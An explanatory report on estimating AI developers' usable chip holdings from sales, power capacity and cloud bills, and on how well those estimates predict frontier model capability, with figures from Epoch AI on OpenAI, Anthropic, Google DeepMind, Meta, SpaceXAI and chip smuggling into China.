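# How well an actor's chip holdings predict its frontier AI capability

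## The question, and the steps from chips to capability

Compute accounting means estimating how much computing power ("compute") each actor has for artificial intelligence (AI) and drawing conclusions from the estimate. The most common conclusion is that an actor with many advanced chips probably has strong AI models, or soon will. At the end of 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used about a third less compute than OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. In November 2026, the two companies' best models were roughly equally capable.

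The research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median compute estimates equivalent to 1,190,000 standard chips for Anthropic and 1,743,000 for OpenAI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed within days, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists these two models at the top of the index. Other testers disagree about the order. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Claude Fable 5.2, while Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test of professional work.

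The two halves of this comparison are almost a year apart. Epoch AI notes that in between, OpenAI committed to roughly tripling its spending on compute and Anthropic moved to secure more compute, so the gap in December 2025 may differ from the gap when the companies trained these models. Even if the dates matched, it would take a good deal of reasoning to get from a count of chips to a prediction about a model.

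### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many calculations at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI's near future, explains that such chips far outperform ordinary processors at AI arithmetic because most of it can run in parallel. To add up fleets of different chips, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its theoretical peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip has a peak of 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 H100e. Real workloads always run below the peak, and the share of it they achieve is called utilisation.

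AI developers use chips mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well or solves the tasks its developer sets. Inference runs a trained model to answer users or do work. Both draw on the same pool of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training, so a developer may have a large fleet because it serves many customers or because it is preparing a large model.

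The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A single H100 running at its full on-paper speed would need about 336 years to perform that many operations. The estimate covers the final training run, which produces the released model, but not the experiments before it.

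### Why more training compute tends to give better models

Researchers at OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, which are among the innovations that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) traces to developers with the most compute. A scaling law is a regularity found by training many models of different sizes and plotting their errors. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, and the model's error in predicting text then falls along a smooth curve. In a simple form:

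L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here L is the error, C is training compute, and E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results. Because α is small, gains come from multiplying compute rather than adding to it. If α were 0.15, for example, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the error by about 29%, and the next tenfold increase would cut what remains of that part by about 29% again.

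Under the same formula, if Anthropic and OpenAI had trained in the same way and used the same share of their chips for training, a third less compute would leave the removable error only about 6% higher. Their near-equal capability is therefore weak evidence against the idea that compute matters. A tenfold gap in compute would test that idea much better.

The formula has two limits. It describes errors in predicting text, whereas people care about what a model can do. It also holds the training method fixed, although methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor for this efficiency. A developer that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as a rival's has the same effective compute as the rival has with 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

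Better algorithms, better data and more skilled researchers all raise that factor. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, can raise it too. In that case, part of the computation ran on somebody else's chips, and the weaker model's compute count excludes the stronger model's training.

### How a capability index works

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of skill, and after a year or two the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores are too close to compare. A capability index avoids these problems by combining many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI counted 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in mid-2026. The index's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI wrote that paper with researchers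 at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which also funded it.

The idea resembles chess ratings, in Epoch AI's own comparison: each model has a single number for its capability, and each benchmark has one for its difficulty. A benchmark also has a slope, which determines how sharply scores rise once a model becomes good enough for it. Epoch AI combines the three in a formula borrowed from educational testing:

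expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

A statistical procedure fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to best reproduce all the observed scores. Two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same test, as long as results from other models link their tests. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

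Epoch AI calculates its index from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates, developers' names or training compute. If the index included compute, using it to test whether compute predicts capability would be circular.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points roughly matched a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. The scores also have error margins, which the November 2026 version of the index converts into probabilities. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model before GPT-6.2, a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

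A single overall score hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. GPT-6 Astra's overall score was 166 in that analysis and 169 in November, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results come in. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between those models and the leading ones.

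### What a lag in months means

People often express a capability gap as a lag, which is the time since the leading models reached a trailing model's current level. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and Epoch AI's data give it a capability score of 157.3. The first model to pass that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6, on March 5. Kimi K3 therefore lagged by a little over four months.

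Estimates of a model's lag have a wide margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which puts its lag between just under three months and about seven, even if the leaders' scores are exactly right. The lag also depends on how fast the leaders improve. Kimi K3 scored 5.2 points below the best model at the time. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared. At that pace, 5.2 points is a little over four months. Older models improved by 6 points a year, a pace at which the same gap would be about ten months.

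These comparisons are backward-looking, as are nearly all published lags, including Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models and the six to seven months that Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for open-weight models in cybersecurity. The record shows when the leader reached a given level, but estimating when the laggard will catch up requires a forecast of the laggard's own pace. If Moonshot gained 14 points a year from July 2026, it would need four to five months to reach the level the leader had in July. At half that pace, it would need almost nine months. The leader would have advanced in the meantime. If the leader kept gaining 14 points a year, Moonshot would draw level in about ten months if it gained 20 points a year, but would never do so if it gained only 14.

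A chip shortage can slow a developer's future progress without yet affecting how far behind it is. A developer that is four months behind could therefore be catching up or about to fall further behind.

### From a chip count to a capability estimate

The full inference runs through five quantities.

| Step | Quantity | How an analyst gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip stock: the AI chips an actor owns, whether or not its AI developers can use them | Count sales, shipments and data centres |
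| 2 | Usable compute: the chips an AI developer can actually run work on, owned or rented, at a given date | Add rented chips; take away those that customers or other parts of the business use |
| 3 | Training compute: the total FLOP spent on training one model | Estimate how many chips the run gets, for how long, and at what utilisation |
| 4 | Effective compute: training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency | Multiply by a factor for algorithms, data and skill, and allow for distillation |
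| 5 | Capability: a score on an index, or a lag in months | Apply the relation between compute and scores found in past models |

The first step, from the chips an actor owns to the chips it can use, can already introduce large errors. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A ranking based only on chips owned would place both among the minor players. Google's stock overstates what Google DeepMind can use, because it includes chips that Google rents to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* warns that it tracks ownership and that most leading developers do not own the chips they use.

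Anyone can test a released model directly, so estimating capability from chip holdings is most useful where direct testing is impossible. Chips are much harder to hide than algorithms or unreleased models because they are physical and expensive, come from few manufacturers, and need buildings and electricity that outsiders can often observe.

Forecasts such as AI 2027 project the supply of chips to estimate what AI will be able to do in future years. Officials who administer export controls, the rules on which advanced chips may go to which countries, want to know how much weaker a rival's AI will be if it gets fewer chips. An intelligence analyst may want to know whether a foreign laboratory already has a model it has not announced. Designers of international agreements to limit AI might need to establish only a ceiling, a level of training that a country could not have reached with the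 chips it has. This is less demanding than the other uses because it does not require knowing how well the country used its chips.

Opinions differ on how well chip holdings predict frontier capability. At one extreme is the view that compute largely decides who leads. Epoch AI calls it the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubts that efficiency can make up for having a tenth as much compute. At the other extreme is the view that scarcity forces developers to economise, and that skilled researchers, helped by published ideas and distillation, can make up for the chips they lack.

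## Counting the chips an actor can use

No public register lists who holds which AI chips. Analysts therefore start with what the chip makers sold, divide the total among owners, and estimate how much of each owner's stock an AI developer can use. Epoch AI publishes a dataset for each stage. The later datasets partly build on the earlier ones, so an error in the sales figures also distorts the estimates for Google's and Meta's AI laboratories. The estimates for OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the AI developer inside Elon Musk's SpaceX, depend much less on sales figures because they start from electrical power and individual sites.

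### From sales to owners

Nvidia chips make up most of the world's AI computing power. The company reports its revenue every quarter but does not consistently break down sales by chip. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's revenue for computing hardware, which rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the one ending in January 2025. It splits this revenue among chip types using Nvidia's remarks to investors, then uses estimated prices to get the number of chips. To count TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google.

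Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the median. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed total shipments for its two main chip generations. It is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, for which it has mostly indirect evidence.

Dividing the chips among owners takes more judgement. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, which constrains their combined purchases but doesn't show each company's share. Epoch AI relies on financial analysts for the individual shares. For example, the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and the closely related H200) in 2024, while Meta bought 224,000. Epoch AI also checks the shares against companies' capital spending. If Meta's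 share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have been a shrinking part of Meta's investment in a year of rapid AI construction. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate of the share to about 13%.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google held the most, with about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These figures don't show how much of that compute Google's own AI researchers can use.

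### From OpenAI's power supply to its chips

OpenAI owns few chips, so records of chip purchases are little help in counting the chips it can use. But it has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI takes these figures to mean IT power, which is the maximum draw of servers and network equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads.

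Converting power capacity to a chip count requires knowing how many watts each installed chip accounts for. A server with H100s draws 1,275 watts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for network and other equipment, which makes about 1,454 watts. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, provides a rare check because it has published both its chip count and its power capacity. It had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts (MW) at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. Nearly all the chips it installed that year were Hoppers, the generation that includes the H100. It added 197,000 chips and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per chip, which is just over 1% above the estimate from Epoch AI's method.

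Newer chips draw more power but do far more arithmetic:

| Nvidia chip | Watts per installed chip | H100e per chip | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 926 | 0.315 | 2,940 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,454 | 1 | 1,454 |
| GB200 (Blackwell generation, on sale since late 2024) | 2,090 | 2.53 | 826 |

The answer for OpenAI therefore depends on its mix of chips, which it has not disclosed. Through 2025 OpenAI used Nvidia chips almost exclusively, mostly on contracts lasting several years. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales outside China, with a delay of about one quarter for installation. Dividing the disclosed power by the resulting chip estimates gives the watts behind each H100e, both for the whole fleet and for each year's additions:

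| End of year | Power | Estimated H100e | Watts per H100e, whole fleet | Watts per H100e, added that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1,940 | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1,550 | 1,410 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1,090 | 960 |

At the end of 2023 OpenAI still had many A100s, which raised its average power per H100-equivalent (H100e) well above the H100's 1,454 watts. It added mostly Hoppers in 2024 and a mixture of Hoppers and Blackwells in 2025. Its power roughly tripled each year, while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled. An analyst who used the H100's wattage would convert 1.9 GW to 1.31 million H100e, which is a quarter too low.

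Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's holdings at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. Rounding contributes little to this range, because a disclosed figure may be off by 50 MW, which is under 3% of the 2025 capacity, though a quarter of the 2023 capacity. Uncertainty about what the figures measure contributes more. Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that OpenAI reported the power of whole buildings, including cooling, in which case it had just over 1 million H100e.

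OpenAI's cloud bill makes that reading less likely. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 total by the price of a year's rent would understate the December fleet, because the fleet grew quickly during the year. If spending grew smoothly, it reached an annual rate of about $24 billion by the end of 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that pays for 1.64 million H100e running around the clock, which is the median estimate from Epoch AI's separate cloud-bill model. The model's interval is wider, at 1.14 to 2.41 million, because it depends on both the rental price and how spending changed during the year.

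The two estimates for 2025 agree more closely than can be expected from methods this imprecise. For the end of 2024, the estimate based on the cloud bill is 506,000 H100e, about 30% higher than the one based on power. It seems fair to expect an error of that size whenever an analyst has only one of the two kinds of evidence.

### Five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI published estimates for five American developers in September 2026, using whatever evidence each company's circumstances allowed:

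| Developer | Median, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Disclosed power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip stock and an estimated share of it |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip stock and an estimated share of it |
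| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Chip counts at two campuses |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were at two campuses near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The company has stated how many chips the campuses hold, and satellite images help date each expansion. Epoch AI's methodology still gives a slightly higher median of 635,000, allowing for some chance that part of an extension was already running in December.

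Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of power. OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small, so Epoch AI widened the error margin. It also adjusted for Anthropic's mix of chips. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2, which provides 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the rest of the fleet, giving an average of 865.

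Other evidence partly supports the result. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic that held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and a site in Mississippi with another 200,000 probably serves Anthropic too. The remaining half a million or so would have to be among the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rents. Anthropic's cloud spending fits the result less well. It was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's, although according to the memo Anthropic had about 74% of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity could explain the difference, or the memo's estimate could be too high.

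The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap, but Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money by then. Estimates for different companies can also share errors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that if Nvidia's total sales were higher than estimated, every customer's holdings would be higher too, and their order might not change.

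The table also counts compute slightly inconsistently. Cloud companies run some Claude models for their own customers, and Anthropic pays for that compute, so it is in Anthropic's total. Microsoft likewise runs OpenAI's models, but at its own expense, and OpenAI's total probably excludes that compute. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by as much as about 25%. OpenAI could not easily have moved those chips to research, which is a good reason to exclude them when estimating what OpenAI can train.

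### Owning chips and using them

Google DeepMind's figure shows how much can disappear between ownership and use. Epoch AI starts with a chip stock of 4.98 million H100e at Google and estimates that 69% of it, or 3.42 million, was installed and running. According to the finance chief of Google's parent company, about half of its AI compute went to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers. DeepMind's models use part of that half too, because businesses buy access to Google's Gemini models through the cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

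3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Fairly solid evidence supports the estimate of about 5 million for the stock. The two shares are largely guesswork, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and they are the main reason DeepMind's interval is so wide. An analyst who assumed that DeepMind could use everything Google owned would overestimate its usable chips by a factor of three and place it far ahead of OpenAI, when the two are roughly level.

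Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents and had perhaps 1.7 million running. Around half of those went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. These systems are very profitable, so Meta has little reason to give them fewer chips.

An ownership count understates the chips available to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent theirs. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, as Forlini (2026) reports from the company's share prospectus in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the whole first half of the year, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Anthropic has started to arrange data centres of its own, but partners will secure the sites and power and lease the capacity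 to it (Forlini, 2026), so an ownership count may keep missing most of its compute for years.

Rented compute can also change hands without any chip moving. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres now shows SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the combined value of the SpaceX agreements at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. From early 2027, either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could lose a large part of its usable compute to SpaceXAI within about three months.

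### Chips that are sold but not yet running

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but that data centres were running only 12 to 16 million of them. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that still has to assemble it into servers. The servers then have to be shipped, installed and connected to power. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut the time to weeks by the end of the year.

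Even a short delay before chips come into use matters because the stock grows so fast. When the number of chips triples in a year, it grows by about a third every three months, so a three-month delay removes about a quarter of the total and a six-month delay about 40%. This is why the count falls from 20 million to 16 or 12 million. The delay also varies between chip models. Early in 2025, overheating in racks of the new GB200 chips reportedly held up many installations for months after delivery, so sales figures overstated usable compute more than usual.

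The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% to 51% of the running total. Smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, image and video models, and scientific work probably use much of the rest. So doubling the world's chips would not necessarily double what any leading developer can use, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares of the total have recently grown.

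Chips in announced projects are even further from being usable. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a site, still under construction, where Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. The site is projected to have 5.1 million H100e at the end of 2028, almost three times OpenAI's entire fleet in December 2025.

### What a single number leaves out

An H100e measures peak arithmetic speed, but chips with the same peak speed can differ in their memory and in how they connect to other chips. To produce each new word, a chip must read much of the model from its memory, so memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic does. Large models also run across many chips that must keep exchanging results, so the connections between chips matter too. Epoch AI cautions that an H100e from an AMD chip may be more or less useful than one from a TPU or a Blackwell, depending on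 the job. Converting chips to H100e works best for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the main limit.

Counting chips in H100e now causes a large error in estimates of inference capacity. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, accounts for memory and communication between chips, according to its summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. On this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that peak arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore do about 77% more of this work than a year earlier. A developer with newer chips can serve its customers with a smaller part of its fleet and use more for training, but a count in H100e does not show this advantage.

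### Chips rented abroad and smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Chinese developers can still rent such chips in another country or buy smuggled ones, and neither leaves a normal record of purchase.

Rented chips stay with a legitimate owner, in a data centre that may appear in every dataset. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, rents chips from Oracle, and an ownership count assigns them to Oracle. Only the cloud company knows who is running what, and a customer can sign up through a subsidiary. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses such compute without something like a know-your-customer rule, which would make cloud companies identify their clients. Epoch AI leaves offshore rentals out of both its ownership data and its smuggling estimate,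 so any total built from those two sources is too low for a company that rents heavily abroad, and nobody outside the industry can say with confidence by how much.

Smuggled chips leave more evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about as much as SpaceXAI used at the time. Epoch AI used two methods to make this estimate.

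One way to estimate the number of smuggled chips is to add up the known cases and scale up for undetected ones. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, and two cases account for nearly 90% of this. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 of them. The missing chips may not all be in China, and courts have not yet ruled on many of the allegations, so Epoch AI discounts the total before scaling it up.

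The scaling depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all 282,000 H100e reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 350,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million. After the discounts, this method gives a median of 530,000.

The other way is to estimate the size of the black market inside China, where selling these chips is not illegal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an amount for buyers who bypass dealers. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers. Its assumptions about their annual sales range from about 200 chips to 12,000, so this result has an even wider interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million, with a median of 700,000.

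Combining the two methods narrows the interval, but some of the added precision isn't real. Epoch AI averages random draws from both models, which reduces the spread as long as the models' errors are unrelated. But several smuggling cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both sets depend on what reporters and prosecutors happened to find.

Earlier estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed the method of counting dealers. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS thought the sellers' figures were probably unreliable. Epoch AI converts the CNAS median for 2024 to 103,000 H100e, with an interval from 13,000 to 599,000. A ChinaTalk analyst extended that estimate through 2025 and reached 452,000 H100e, with an interval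 from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI used the CNAS approach in its own market model but arrived at a higher total, largely because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were powerful Blackwells.

Customs records provide evidence that does not depend on dealers or informants. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and some of the servers may have held no AI chips. Still, such a large gap on one route fits better with several hundred thousand smuggled H100e than with a few tens of thousands. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government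 records, Southeast Asian trade data and company data to trace three likely routes to Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities. This kind of work shows that particular buyers have restricted chips, but it does not give a national total.

### How the count has changed in 2026

Figures for December 2025 are already far out of date. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's data insights also report that Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Google's whole stock of TPUs at the end of 2025 was about 3.7 million. Until the end of 2025, it was safe to assign every TPU to Google, but Broadcom planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

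No full set of estimates exists for the five developers in late 2026. Forecasts that Epoch AI collected in May put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of the year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a similar figure for Anthropic, 5 GW, from the news site The Information. Five gigawatts would be 4.6 million H100e at the 1,090 watts per H100e of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, or 6.1 million at the GB200's 826 watts. Either way, each company would have several times as many H100e as it had a year earlier.

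Both methods that worked for OpenAI in 2025 are becoming less reliable. The power method assumed a fleet of Nvidia chips, but OpenAI has now agreed to rent 457 MW of AMD chips over six years (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). That is about a quarter of the power it had at the end of 2025. Nvidia has also begun to ship its next-generation Rubin chips, which will change the watts per H100e again.

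The bill method is unreliable because the price of compute varies widely. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100e. That is $4.50 an hour per H100e, more than two and a half times the $1.70 that fits OpenAI's 2025 bill. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, which would pay for about 2.7 million H100e at $1.70 but only 1 million at $4.50. Anthropic has both long contracts and expensive short-term ones, so unless their terms are known, its bill is a much better guide to how fast its compute is growing than to how much it has.

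## Estimating what training the chips allow

After estimating how many usable chips a developer has, an analyst estimates how much of those chips' computing goes into training a single model. Developers split their chips between inference and research and development (R&D), and most R&D compute goes to experiments. Only the final training runs count towards the released models' training compute.

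### How developers divide their chips

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their chips between R&D and inference, so spending figures are the best evidence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, which puts R&D at about 74% of the total. That share fell to half in 2025, when OpenAI was serving around a billion users. In Epoch AI's breakdown for other companies, R&D accounted for about 60% of compute spending at Anthropic in 2025, 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, are for the parts of 2025 that their accounts cover.

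These shares can change quickly. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns its workloads to different types of chips across several cloud companies, so it can move much of its work between machines. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, the company's accounts don't show the current split because their figure for "compute and infrastructure" includes more than the cost of serving customers.

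R&D also uses a growing amount of inference. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. An analyst who assigns all inference to customers will therefore underestimate how much compute goes to research.

### Why final training runs take a small share

Before a developer commits to a large run, it trains many smaller models to find out which ideas work. It also generates artificial training data and trains some models it never releases.

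*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the size of final runs at three companies. The 2024 figures for OpenAI come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of their final runs separately.

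They matched each period's spending to models released about a quarter later, since a developer pays for a model's training before it releases the model. For the Chinese companies, they then converted the models' training compute into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu usually took the peak speed to be 989 trillion operations per second, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. On these assumptions, a pre-training run of 10^25 FLOP could cost from $12 million to $56 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs to see how much the totals could vary.

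| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Final runs took a minority of R&D spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others. This is decent evidence that experiments usually cost more than final runs, but much weaker evidence that final runs take any particular share, such as a tenth.

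MiniMax's share, for example, depends heavily on its video models. One of them, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. If Denain and Wu leave out the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but this is a lower bound because they could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the R&D total. Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3% because its R&D figure covers only payments to outside compute providers, not its own hardware.

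OpenAI's share is based on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. They listed $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research compute, whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute. If the period was four years, research compute was $4 billion, total R&D was $7 billion, and the final runs' share was about 7%.

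One model, GPT-4.5, also accounted for most of OpenAI's spending on final runs in that period. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges is about 63,000 chips for four months, at a cost of roughly $390 million. Without GPT-4.5, final runs would have been only about 2% of R&D spending.

A training run that accounts for a tenth of a company's spending for the year can still occupy a large part of its chips while it lasts. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the start of 2024 and 386,000 at the end, so it had perhaps 200,000 in the middle of the year. Training GPT-4.5 would then have occupied between a fifth and a half of its chips for several months.

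All these shares measure spending, which differs from the share of FLOP because experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final runs. Chips stand idle between experiments, after failures and during debugging. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that took a tenth of the spending would account for about 18% of the FLOP. The spending share is the useful one for estimating a final run, because developers rent chips by the hour. A tenth of the spending is therefore roughly a tenth of the chip time, and the analyst can then apply the final run's own utilisation.

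### From chip time to FLOP

The calculation multiplies five quantities:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds × share

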